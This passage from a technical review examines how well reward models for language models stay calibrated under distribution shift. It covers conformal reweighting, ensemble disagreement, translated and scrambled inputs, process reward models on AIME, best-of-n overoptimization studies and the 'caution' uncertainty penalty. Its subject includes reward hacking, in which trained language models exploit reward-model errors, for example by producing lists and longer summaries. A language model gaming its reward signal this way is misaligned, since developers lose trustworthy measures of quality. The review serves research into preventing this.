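The experiments did not test these points. Pan and colleagues evaluated only rating predictions, on the ordinary test sets of HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. For each method, they measured prediction error on the half of the answers with the lowest uncertainty. On UltraFeedback, the mean absolute error was 0.461 for their method, 0.470 for the best alternative and 0.832 for a model without uncertainty estimates, measured on a random half. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it was 0.016 for their method and 0.052 for the best alternative.

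These results show that the method identifies answers on which its own predictions are accurate. Because each method makes different predictions, the results reflect the quality of both the predictions and the uncertainty estimates. Pan and colleagues do not report how often the intervals contained the rating. They also give no results on shifted data or from reinforcement learning, although they claim in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking. They list the lack of reinforcement-learning tests and the risk of severe distribution shift as limitations.

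### What reweighting for shift requires

Conformal prediction can work without exchangeability if the developer knows how the new data differ. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) weights each calibration example by how likely it is, relative to the others, to appear at test time. When only the inputs change, the weight is the probability of the input in the new data divided by its probability in the calibration data. People must still rate any given answer as they did before, so new labellers with different standards would invalidate the method.

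For best-of-n with an unchanged language model, the weights are easy to calculate. If a share F of ordinary answers to the prompt score lower than a given answer, and there are no ties, best-of-n makes that answer

n × F^(n−1)

times as likely as before. At n = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile gets a weight of 13.8 and an answer at the median gets 0.0005. The calibration then depends on a few high-scoring examples. A thousand calibration answers are worth about 121 equally weighted ones at n = 16, and only about 20 at n = 100. So the developer needs many more trusted ratings, particularly of the answers that the reward model scores highest.

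Reinforcement learning makes this much harder. If the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model is 10, its answers are about 22,000 times as probable under the trained model as under the starting model, taking the geometric mean. Few or no calibration answers from the starting model would resemble them, and weighting can't make up for missing ratings if the calibration data contain nothing similar. The calculation also includes the new answer's own weight. If that equals the combined weight of all the relevant calibration examples, one of Jonkers and Ziegel's methods can only narrow the probability that the rating is below a given value to a range 0.5 wide.

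Developers usually have to estimate the weights, which adds another source of error. Jonkers and Ziegel allow each true weight to lie within a range around its estimate, and widen the band to cover every combination of weights in those ranges. The guarantee then holds only if the ranges contain the true weights. In their experiments on simulated data and on the design of biological molecules, the bands grew wider under stronger shifts and narrower with more data. They did not test the method on reward models.

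## Measurements of calibration on shifted inputs

Developers rarely know exactly how new inputs will differ from the training data, so they have to measure whether a reward model stays calibrated on them. A clean test would compute the same calibration measure for one reward model on familiar and unfamiliar comparisons, with equally reliable labels for both. Few studies come close to this design, and those that do cover summaries, machine translation and competition mathematics.

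### Ensemble disagreement on summaries

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving trained ensembles on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, starting from language models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The full training set had 92,858 comparisons. They tested the ensembles out of distribution on 2,284 comparisons of news summaries.

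The predicted preference probabilities matched the observed frequencies well on both Reddit and news summaries, and the match improved with larger models and more training data. Gleave and Irving judged this from diagrams with ten bins and did not report expected calibration error (ECE). If the news comparisons were spread evenly across the bins, each bin would hold about 228, and its accuracy would vary by about three percentage points by chance.

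The shift was also mild. The largest model agreed with the labellers on 64.8% of Reddit comparisons and 65.9% of news comparisons, a difference within the margin of error. A reward model that is just as accurate on new text can stay calibrated without becoming less confident.

The disagreement between ensemble members was much less useful than the average prediction. Gleave and Irving wanted to use it to decide which comparisons people should label. Their program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and requested a label for the one where the members' probabilities varied most, until it had 4,096 labels. Reward models trained on these labels were no more accurate than ones trained on labels for randomly chosen comparisons. In earlier work, a similar rule had helped in about three quarters of the simulated-robot and Atari tasks.

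The fault could lie in the disagreement itself or in how the program used it. To find out, Gleave and Irving needed the true preference probability for each pair, which cannot be determined from a single human label. They trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then drew new labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on part of the relabelled data, and measured each ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its predictions and the first model's probabilities.

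The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for an ensemble of three and 0.36 for an ensemble of 42. If disagreement and error were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that, of two random comparisons, the one with more disagreement also has the larger error 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues later supported this explanation. Gleave and Irving also suggested, from the upward trend, that thousands of members might be enough. However, the artificial ground truth came from another reward model, so any mistake that model shared with the ensemble did not count as an error. Disagreement between members might track errors against real human preferences even less well.

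Disagreement between reward models may be more informative on extreme answers. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between two reward models correlated with the gold reward at −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on answers from a language model they had trained to make the two disagree.

### Translated and scrambled text

LeVine and colleagues controlled the shift directly. Their machine-translated summaries tested calibration as well as accuracy. The reward model came from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, and the figures for translated text are averages over three languages:

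| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration was poor on the English originals, and translating the prompts improved it. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives about 87% on the English originals, 81% with translated prompts and 86% with translated answers. Under that assumption, translating the prompts reduced overconfidence because it lowered confidence by six points and accuracy by only two. Translating the answers lowered accuracy by almost seven points and confidence by only one.

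LeVine and colleagues varied the size of the shift by scrambling the English text, inserting, deleting or replacing words at random with a set probability at each word. When they scrambled the answers lightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became more overconfident. When they scrambled them heavily, confidence also fell sharply, and the ECE ended up lower than on the original text. Results for the translated answers were similar to those for answers scrambled with a probability of about 15%.

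Scrambling the prompts had far less effect, and even completely random prompts lowered accuracy and confidence less than LeVine and colleagues expected. A reward model that mostly ignores the prompt will keep its calibration when the prompts change, but this stability is hardly a strength, because no one can judge whether a summary is accurate without the text it summarises.

The good calibration on heavily scrambled answers depends on labels that may no longer mean anything, as LeVine and colleagues acknowledge. Labellers compared the original summaries, and once both are scrambled into random words, neither is better and the old label is effectively random. A reward model that gives both scrambled summaries similar rewards will predict a probability near 50%, be right about half of the time, and get an ECE near zero. It is reassuring that the model did not stay confident on nonsense, but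 overoptimization involves unfamiliar answers that score far above ordinary ones, and the large difference in rewards produces high confidence.

Light scrambling can also make labels wrong, since it may garble the better summary and leave the worse one readable. Like other label noise, this makes the model look more overconfident than it is. Translation is less likely to reverse a preference because it keeps most of each summary's content. The overconfidence on translated summaries is therefore better evidence that calibration can fail on inputs close to the training data.

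LeVine and colleagues also tested a warning signal for unfamiliar inputs, the energy score, which they adapted from image classification:

energy score = −log(e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. A higher score is supposed to mean a less familiar pair. The calculation needs only the rewards, so a developer can use it with a reward model whose weights and training data are secret.

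The AUROC for separating translated pairs from English ones was 0.73 when only the answers were translated, 0.63 when only the prompts were, and 0.77 when both were. At a threshold that accepts 95% of English pairs, the detector would also accept 71% of the pairs with translated answers. This is weak, since ordinary language-identification software does the task almost perfectly. On scrambled text, the energy score still worked better than the reward model's confidence.

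The energy score has little theoretical support in a reward model. Rewards of 1.2 and 0.4 give a score of −1.57. Adding 4 to both rewards does not change the preference between the answers, but it lowers the score to −5.57, which makes the pair look more familiar. Higher rewards always lower the score, so an answer that exploits the reward model to get an extremely high reward would look especially familiar.

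### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ* made the broadest comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, in February 2026. It trained four kinds of model:

| Method | Set-up | Largest base model |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small neural networks on fixed embeddings | 32 billion parameters |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 adapters of rank 16 | 4 billion |
| Monte Carlo dropout with DPO | 20 random selections per answer | 4 billion |
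| Bayesian linear head | one linear layer on fixed embeddings | 32 billion |

Some of the base models were general-purpose Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The others were Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters that the Skywork developers had already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs.

*RewardUQ* chose training settings, such as learning rates and penalty weights, on UltraFeedback, using about 62,000 pairs for training and 1,000 for validation. It also trained models on the Skywork preference data (77,000 pairs) and the data (273,000 pairs) for Tulu 3, an open chat model. It then tested every model on RewardBench, computed the measures separately for the benchmark's chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning categories, and averaged the results.

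ECE on RewardBench was generally below 0.1 for all four methods. Bound calibration error was generally below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. *RewardUQ* suggests that overfitting is the cause.

A model can have a low ECE because it gives many pairs a probability near 0.5. The smaller models did this, and their few more confident predictions were slightly overconfident. Averaging ECE across categories could also hide poor calibration in one of them. For example, an average of 0.08 might come from 0.04 in three categories and 0.20 in the fourth.

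The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. Larger base models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their greater overconfidence.

The base model mattered more than the method. Starting from Skywork-Reward-V2 raised both accuracy and the share of pairs on which the model was confident and right. The gain was largest for the two methods that use fixed embeddings, because they cannot improve the features they are given. On the general-purpose Qwen3 models, these two methods did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which adjust the language model itself. Most earlier studies of reward uncertainty started from general-purpose models, so their results may understate what the methods can do.

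These results are encouraging about calibration under shift, but they cannot show how much shift worsens it. RewardBench differs from all three training sets, yet *RewardUQ* does not vary the distance between training and test data. *RewardUQ* required an ECE of at most 0.05 on the UltraFeedback validation pairs, so a value near 0.1 on RewardBench would suggest that the error had roughly doubled. Part of that rise would not be due to shift, because picking the best of many settings on 1,000 pairs favours settings whose validation ECE is low by luck, and the two datasets also differ in difficulty and label quality.

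Skywork-Reward-V2 may have helped because its 26 million pairs produced embeddings that make uncertainty easier to estimate, or because the pairs included many comparisons like those in RewardBench, which made the test less unfamiliar. Testing on comparisons that clearly differ from all of those pairs could separate the two explanations.

Other reward models have been less well calibrated on the same benchmark. Shen and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.183 on RewardBench for a model that was also trained on UltraFeedback. Good calibration on RewardBench is therefore possible but depends on how developers train the model.

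### Process reward models on competition problems

Process reward models score the individual steps of a solution, usually in mathematics. They learn from whether a step is correct or how often it leads to a correct answer, rather than from people's preferences between answers. Their calibration is easier to test because researchers can have a language model finish the same partial solution many times and count how often it reaches the correct answer.

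*Know What You Don't Know* did this in 2025 for six language models, using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as its main process reward model. The familiar test was MATH500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset. The unfamiliar test was the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a much harder competition for high-school students. This table shows the ECE before and after the recalibration that the paper proposes, along with the share of AIME problems that each language model solved in a single attempt:

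| Language model | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after | AIME problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 | 2.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 | 9.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 | 8.9% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 | 7.8% |
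| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 | 14.1% |

Before recalibration, the ECE was higher on AIME than on MATH500 for every language model except the weakest. Overestimates accounted for at least 96% of each language model's Brier score on AIME, compared with 71% to 92% on MATH500. For R1-Qwen-7B, the figures imply an average predicted success rate of about 65%, when the true rate was about 14%.

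One cause of miscalibration is that the process reward model's input doesn't identify the language model that will finish the solution. A promising first step leads to a correct answer more often if R1-Qwen-7B continues it than if Llama-3.2-1B does, but the step gets the same score in both cases, so the score can't be calibrated for both models.

The paper's remedy is to retrain the final layer. It has a language model attempt 500 problems from the MATH training set and estimates the chance of success from each intermediate step by generating many continuations. It then trains a new layer to predict several quantiles of that chance. The 50% quantile is the recalibrated estimate, and a low quantile, such as the 10% quantile, is a cautious one.

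Standard recalibration methods did worse than the new layer. *Know What You Don't Know* tested temperature scaling, isotonic regression (which fits a rising curve from scores to success rates) and histogram binning (which replaces each score with the success rate in its bin). These methods often helped with weak language models, whose success the process reward model overestimated almost everywhere, but they typically failed on AIME. Each converts a given score into the same probability on every problem. Suppose a score of 0.9 means an 80% chance of success on MATH problems but a 20% chance on AIME problems. A correction fitted to MATH would then overestimate the chance of success on AIME by 60 percentage points. The new layer can use the problem itself, so it can give lower estimates for problems that look hard.

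The low success rate on AIME makes the large improvement there less impressive. A rule that always predicted failure would have an ECE close to the share of problems solved. For five of the six language models, the rule's ECE is about the same as or lower than the recalibrated ECE. Recalibration clearly beats the rule only for R1-Qwen-7B, with an ECE of 0.069 compared with about 0.141 for the rule.

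*Know What You Don't Know* also reports the average calibration error, which gives every bin equal weight however few predictions it contains. After recalibration, this error was still between 0.13 and 0.40 on AIME. Most estimates on such hard problems must be low, so the large remaining gaps are probably in the sparsely filled bins with high estimates, which are the ones that matter for best-of-n.

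Overestimated success has a practical cost when a system uses it to decide how many answers to generate. If each answer has a chance p of being correct, the number needed to get at least one correct answer with probability C is

log(1 − C) / log(1 − p).

If each answer has a 14% chance of being correct, the system needs 31 answers to have a 99% chance of including a correct one (C = 0.99). If it estimates the chance per answer at 65%, it generates only five and has a 53% chance of including a correct one. On MATH500, the original scores overestimated the chance of success so much that the rule generated about one answer per problem. Llama-3.2-1B solved 23% of the problems this way, compared with 48% for best-of-64. With the recalibrated low quantile, the rule generated about 41 answers per problem, and the model solved 46%.

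These results do not transfer directly to reward models for chat. A mathematical answer is right or wrong, so labellers do not disagree and the scores have no arbitrary offset. But the study shows that a correction that works on familiar problems can fail on unfamiliar ones, so a test of recalibration should include both.

### Other recent measurements

Several other papers from 2025 and 2026 report calibration on public benchmarks, but none compares it with the same model's calibration on familiar data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports ECE and accuracy on RewardBench for three models. The baseline, Qwen-2.5-32B, had an ECE of 26.7% and an accuracy of 69.6%. The paper's first reward model had an ECE of 10.6% and an accuracy of 81.0%, and its best had 5.2% and 90.9%. Training improved both measures, but without an ECE on held-out training data, one cannot tell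 whether the remaining 5.2% comes from distribution shift.

*WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on ordinary users' conversations with chatbots and measured their calibration on the standard part of RM-Bench. It converted each difference in rewards to a confidence with the formula σ(a × difference + b), fitting a and b on half of the benchmark and measuring expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half. This shows how well a reward model can be calibrated once labels from the new source are available. A developer who meets an unexpected shift has no such labels and would have to use values of a and b fitted on older data.

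Thies and colleagues covered more reward models, taking all the Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard except two trained with quantile regression. The models had different training data, so RewardBench 2 was closer to some models' training data than to others', and the link between calibration and accuracy is not adjusted for this.

Thies and colleagues also report an incorrect formula for their probabilities. It divides an answer's reward by the sum of the four rewards, but the Bradley-Terry model requires the exponentials of the rewards. For two answers with rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, the formula gives the better one a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.69, and it can give values below 0 or above 1 when some rewards are negative. If their code follows the formula, their ECE values do not measure the calibration of the probabilities that the reward models were trained to predict.

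*SWE-RM* (2025) extends the idea to reward models that judge whether a software agent has completed a task. It argues that a calibrated reward model adds no systematic bias to reinforcement learning, whereas a high ECE distorts the updates. Calibration alone is not enough, because a constant score can be calibrated without rewarding successful attempts more than failed ones.

Some studies measure whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar data. Sun and colleagues found that it did, as did Xu and colleagues on unfamiliar benchmarks. Calibrated uncertainty must rise when errors become more common, but a rise does not establish calibration, because uncertainty could double while errors grow tenfold. Sun and colleagues also report log loss on RewardBench, which tests the predicted probabilities, but a single log loss combines accuracy with calibration.

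### Common findings and untested shifts

The studies that identify the direction of the error mostly find overconfidence. They find it on translated answers, on competition mathematics, and in the more confident predictions of small reward models in *RewardUQ*. But calibration does not get steadily worse with distance from the training data. In LeVine and colleagues' experiments, whether the prompts or the answers had changed mattered more than that distance, and mild changes to the answers harmed calibration more than extreme ones.

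The measurements also support predicted preference probabilities more than separate estimates of epistemic uncertainty. The probabilities stayed well calibrated on news summaries and reasonably well calibrated on RewardBench. In the one study that compared ensemble disagreement with a known preference probability, disagreement only weakly tracked the error. The low bound errors in *RewardUQ* are inconclusive because wide intervals can produce them without identifying which predictions are wrong.

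The largest gap is in measuring calibration on answers that the reward model itself selected. None of these studies measured how a preference reward model's ECE changes as n grows in best-of-n sampling, or during reinforcement learning. They also didn't test one reward model on answers from successive generations of language models with the same prompts and labellers.

The evidence on languages comes from one small model and machine-translated summaries, so it is weak evidence about text that people wrote in those languages. No study changed the labellers while keeping the answers fixed, although a reward model trained on one group's judgements may be miscalibrated for another group. The only evidence here on exact, checkable instructions is the weak link between calibration and accuracy that Thies and colleagues found.

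Developers could fill some of these gaps cheaply for their own systems. With 400 new human comparisons of high-scoring answers, the standard error of an accuracy near 70% is 2.3 percentage points. That sample could reveal overconfidence as large as the 20 points LeVine and colleagues found on translated answers, but it would be too small to estimate a detailed calibration curve.

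## Best-of-n experiments with a known correct reward

In best-of-n experiments, an imperfect reward model, called the proxy, selects one of n answers. A trusted standard then scores that answer, and this score is the gold reward. Plotting the gold reward against n shows where extra samples stop improving the selected answer and start making it worse. Because the experiments measure the quality of the selected answer, they test whether an uncertainty estimate improves selection, not whether the estimate is calibrated.

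### The origin of the design

Finding the n at which the true reward peaks takes many measurements of small differences, which would be too expensive with human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs. As n grew, the gold score of the answer the proxy scored highest rose, peaked and then fell.

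Its gain over a single answer followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the answers best-of-n returns and ordinary ones, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The peak is at d = α/(2β), and the decline after it is slow. If the peak is at n = 100, about a quarter of the gain has gone by n = 10,000. Independent, normally distributed errors could not cause any decline, as Gao and colleagues point out, so the proxies must also make errors of another kind, such as large overestimates of rare answers.

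Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measured the effect of data in more detail, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons with and without label noise. It fitted the peak gain to a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Under this formula, increasing M from 600 to 4,800 adds 0.38b to the peak, while increasing it from 38,400 to 300,000 adds only 0.30b. Postponing overoptimization with more data therefore takes a steeply rising number of comparisons, which is one reason to look for a less data-intensive remedy in uncertainty estimates.

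Most of these studies save computation by reusing one large set of answers for every n. For n = 2, four answers ranked by proxy score form six possible pairs. The top answer has the higher score in three pairs, the second in two, the third in one and the last in none, so the estimate weights their gold rewards by 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. When n equals the size of the whole set, the estimate uses only one answer per prompt, so the curve is noisiest at the largest n, where overoptimization should be worst.

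### Ensembles with a gold reward model

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used this design to test ensembles. Their language model was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family. Their gold reward was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences, from the research toolkit AlpacaFarm. They trained ensembles of five proxies with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each. They trained the members of each ensemble on the same data, varying only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples.

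Gao and colleagues had used labels without errors. To imitate disagreement among human labellers, Coste and colleagues also trained ensembles on data with 25% of the labels reversed. They compared three ways of combining the ensemble's scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus 0.5 times the variance. Hahami and colleagues later derived a general formula that includes all three. For each of 1,000 prompts, best-of-n chose among up to 12,500 answers. Generating and scoring the answers took about 700 hours on an A100 GPU.

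With the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting responses by the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimization, while using the lowest score or a variance penalty did not. With clean labels, overoptimization was hard to produce within 12,500 samples, so those results show that ensembles select better responses more than they show that ensembles prevent overoptimization.

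Percentage gains in reward depend on where the scale has its zero, so win rates are easier to interpret. This table shows how often the ensemble's choice had a higher gold reward than a single proxy's choice at n = 12,500, with noisy labels:

| Size of each proxy | Mean | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |

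A rule no better than a single proxy would score 50%, so plain averaging provides about two thirds of the ensemble's advantage at the smallest size and about 95% at the other two. The variance penalty adds a little, although a win rate might not reflect a few prompts on which averaging selects a much worse response. Taking the lowest score gave 58.3% with the 44-million-parameter proxies, about the same as the other rules.

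In the study, ensembles of four members did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member added little. Most reasonable penalty weights worked. Loss on held-out comparisons did not predict robustness, since the individual proxy with the highest loss showed no overoptimization, while others with a lower loss did.

### Ensembles trained on human judgements

Two months later, Eisenstein and colleagues ran similar experiments with human preference labels. They compared ensembles of five reward models from the same pretraining run with ensembles of five from different runs. The evaluator was a larger T5 reward model, fine-tuned on the same human judgements. It was more accurate than the proxies on held-out pairs (79.5% on Reddit summaries, against 71.4% for the largest proxies). However, it had not produced the labels and could be wrong about them.

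A single reward model with 3 billion parameters gave an average score of 2.88 to the summaries it picked as the best of 64, up from 0.67 for single summaries. Other reward models from the same pretraining run gave the picked summaries 2.63, and reward models from different pretraining runs gave them 2.35. The overestimate measured with models that shared pretraining was therefore less than half of that measured with models that did not.

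The best-of-n results follow the same order. The table shows how often the evaluator preferred the selected answer to an ordinary answer from the language model, with reward models of 3 billion parameters:

| Method | Reddit summaries, n = 64 | Helpful dialogue, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Shared pretraining, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Shared pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% |
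| Different pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |

Different pretraining helped, but subtracting the standard deviation as a penalty did not. Across three model sizes and both kinds of ensemble, the penalty lowered the win rate on dialogue in all six cases, by up to 1.9 percentage points. On summaries, it raised the win rate in three of the six cases, by at most one point. An ensemble's benefit in best-of-n can therefore come almost entirely from averaging out errors rather than from its uncertainty estimate.

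Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM-2-Large, a language model that had not seen the preference data, to compare the answers. Single reward models were again significantly worse on both tasks. On summaries, ensembles whose members had different pretraining again did better than the other ensembles, but on dialogue the difference between the two kinds was not statistically significant.

The study's best-known result, that ensembles do not eliminate overoptimization, comes from reinforcement learning. After training against an ensemble whose members had different pretraining, about half of the language model's dialogue answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. A language model trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since making fewer claims leaves less room for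 error. The ensemble members all favoured the same changes.

### Why one study is more hopeful

Both studies found that ensembles beat single reward models and that most of the improvement comes from averaging. Coste and colleagues concluded that the conservative rules practically eliminate overoptimization, but Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles only reduce it.

The labels explain part of the difference. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, any bias of the gold model counts as correct. If it overrates long answers, the proxies learn to do the same, and their choices count as an improvement. The label errors that Coste and colleagues added were also random, so they favoured no particular style, whereas people's labels can consistently favour one. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisation data, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones, and reinforcement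 learning exaggerated this preference, producing summaries twice as long.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) formally describes both outcomes. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, then as the ensemble grows, the resulting language model converges to the one that training on the gold reward would produce. If the reward models share a bias, it converges instead to a language model optimized for their biased average.

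Eisenstein and colleagues also selected less strongly than Coste and colleagues. They stopped at n = 64, where the KL divergence is at most 3.2, while Coste and colleagues went to n = 12,500, where it is 8.4. Eisenstein and colleagues' evaluator scores clearly declined only in reinforcement learning, which moved the language model much further. On best-of-n alone, the two studies do not contradict each other. Neither result shows how best-of-12,500 would perform with an ensemble trained on human labels.

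Coste and colleagues relied mainly on gold scores, while Eisenstein and colleagues also counted lists, characters and numbers. These counts can reveal a change in style that a reward model would fail to detect or even reward.

### The Laplace approximation in the same setting

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested their Laplace approximation on LoRA weights. The gold model was the same, and a Pythia language model of the same size again generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The proxy was a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. Without a penalty, best-of-n selection overoptimized the proxy reward at large n. Subtracting a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance raised the gold reward at large n, and the variance penalty did slightly better at smaller n.

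An ordinary ensemble also beat the single proxy by a wide margin, and applying the Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved it further. These results are more favourable to uncertainty penalties than those of Eisenstein and colleagues. However, Yang and colleagues report them only as curves for several penalty weights, and a developer without a gold reward would have to choose a weight without seeing those curves.

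Yang and colleagues also found that the penalty grew at large n, and took this as a promising sign that the method detects unfamiliar answers. The growth shows that best-of-n moves towards answers whose rewards depend on poorly determined weights. Yang and colleagues could have used their gold scores to test whether the penalty was also largest for the answers that the proxy overrated most, which the growth alone does not show.

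### The caution penalty

Yu and colleagues proposed a different estimate in April 2026. Their method, caution, needs only one reward model and leaves it unchanged. It avoids answers that it predicts badly, reversing an idea from reinforcement learning called curiosity, in which a program seeks out situations that it predicts badly.

The method works in three steps:

1. Take the internal features that the reward model computes for an answer at its tenth layer. Call this list of numbers T.
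2. Train a smaller network, the predictor, to output the same numbers from the same text. Its output is P, and training minimises the squared distance ‖P − T‖². The training answers come from the language model itself, so they need no labels.
3. At test time, use the squared distance as the uncertainty u, and choose the answer with the highest value of reward − λu.

The predictor should reproduce the features well for answers like those it trained on and badly for others. Yu and colleagues rescale rewards and uncertainties to a mean of zero and a variance of one before combining them.

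The main tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the language model and a small OpenAssistant reward model as the proxy. The predictor learned from up to 5,000 answers to training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Correctness against the known solution served as the gold reward. MATH-500 tested harder maths, and BIG-Bench Hard tested a mixture of reasoning tasks unlike anything in the predictor's training. The table shows accuracy in percent:

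| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best n | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

At n = 512, adding the penalty improved on the reward model alone on every benchmark, but it did not stop overoptimization entirely. Between its best n and n = 512, the combined score's accuracy fell by 7.5 points on BIG-Bench Hard and by 1.5 points on GSM8K, although Yu and colleagues describe the improvement on GSM8K as monotonic. The 15.5% gain they report on GSM8K is relative and compares the combined score at its best n with the reward model at n = 512. With both at n = 512, the gain is 9.6 percentage points.

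A smaller n would have achieved much of this without any penalty. At its best n, the reward model alone came within two points of the combined score at n = 512 on GSM8K, and did better than it on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard. However, Yu and colleagues identified each best n from the test results, which a developer could not do in advance. The penalty is therefore still useful in practice because it makes performance less sensitive to a bad choice of n.

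### The linear theorem

The theorem behind caution represents each answer as a list of features with a joint normal distribution. The true reward is a weighted sum of the familiar features only. The reward model weights those features correctly but also gives weight to some unfamiliar features that are unrelated to quality.

Suppose the true reward q and the irrelevant part z both have variance 1. The reward model's score is q + z, which is the normal example from the theory of selection, so the winner of best-of-16 has an average true quality of 1.25, compared with 1.77 for a perfect reward model. If there is a single unfamiliar feature and the predictor works perfectly, its error is |z|. With λ = 1, the pessimistic score is

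q + z − |z|,

which equals q when z is positive and q − 2|z| when z is negative. About half of the candidates are therefore compared on true quality alone, and the others can win only if their true quality is higher still. The winner's average true quality is at least 1.40.

The theorem bounds the method's loss, compared with a perfect reward model, by a constant that does not depend on n. In this example, the constant is 0.80. Ordinary best-of-n loses 0.52 at n = 16 and 0.95 at n = 1,000, and its loss keeps growing. Its loss passes 0.80 at around 200 samples, but the method does better than ordinary best-of-n well before that.

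The predictor's error indicates which features are unfamiliar because those features never appear in its training answers. Its weights for them stay at their random initial values, as the weights of linear ensemble heads do in directions without data.

The experiments do not fit the theorem's assumptions well. The theorem assumes that the predictor trains on answers without the unfamiliar features and that the candidates contain them. In the GSM8K experiment, training answers and candidates come from the same language model and the same kind of problem, so an odd feature in the candidates should be about as common in the training answers. The theorem also assumes that unfamiliar features never make an answer better, which rules out unusual but excellent answers.

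The theorem also uses a different target network, one with random weights, while caution uses the reward model's features. Yu and colleagues tested both on GSM8K. Accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9% with random targets, the version closest to the theorem, compared with 81.0% with reward-model features.

### Ablations of caution

Yu and colleagues varied λ from 0, which they label as reward only, to 1, which they label as penalty only. This means that λ acts as a mixing weight in these tests, with the reward weighted by 1 − λ, rather than as the multiplier in the printed formula. Accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was:

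| λ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.2% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 79.8% |

Yu and colleagues give the uncertainty weight for their main experiments as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another. Only 0.8 is consistent with the headline result of 81.1%. At that setting the uncertainty counts four times as much as the reward, so the combined score is closer to a typicality score adjusted by the reward model than to a corrected reward.

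Predictors selected worse answers when they imitated the features more accurately. Predictors with the reward model's architecture reached a training loss of 0.127 and an accuracy of 78.4% to 80.2% at n = 512. Simpler predictors had losses of 0.242 to 0.281 and accuracies of 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues explain that a strong predictor also reproduces the features of unfamiliar answers, which removes the warning signal. A developer therefore cannot tune the predictor by its training loss and needs answers with known correctness to choose the architecture.

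Accuracy at the largest sample size rose from 77% using two layers of the reward model to 84% using ten. That test covered only 100 problems, so each figure has a standard error of about four points.

### Reward error, typicality and format

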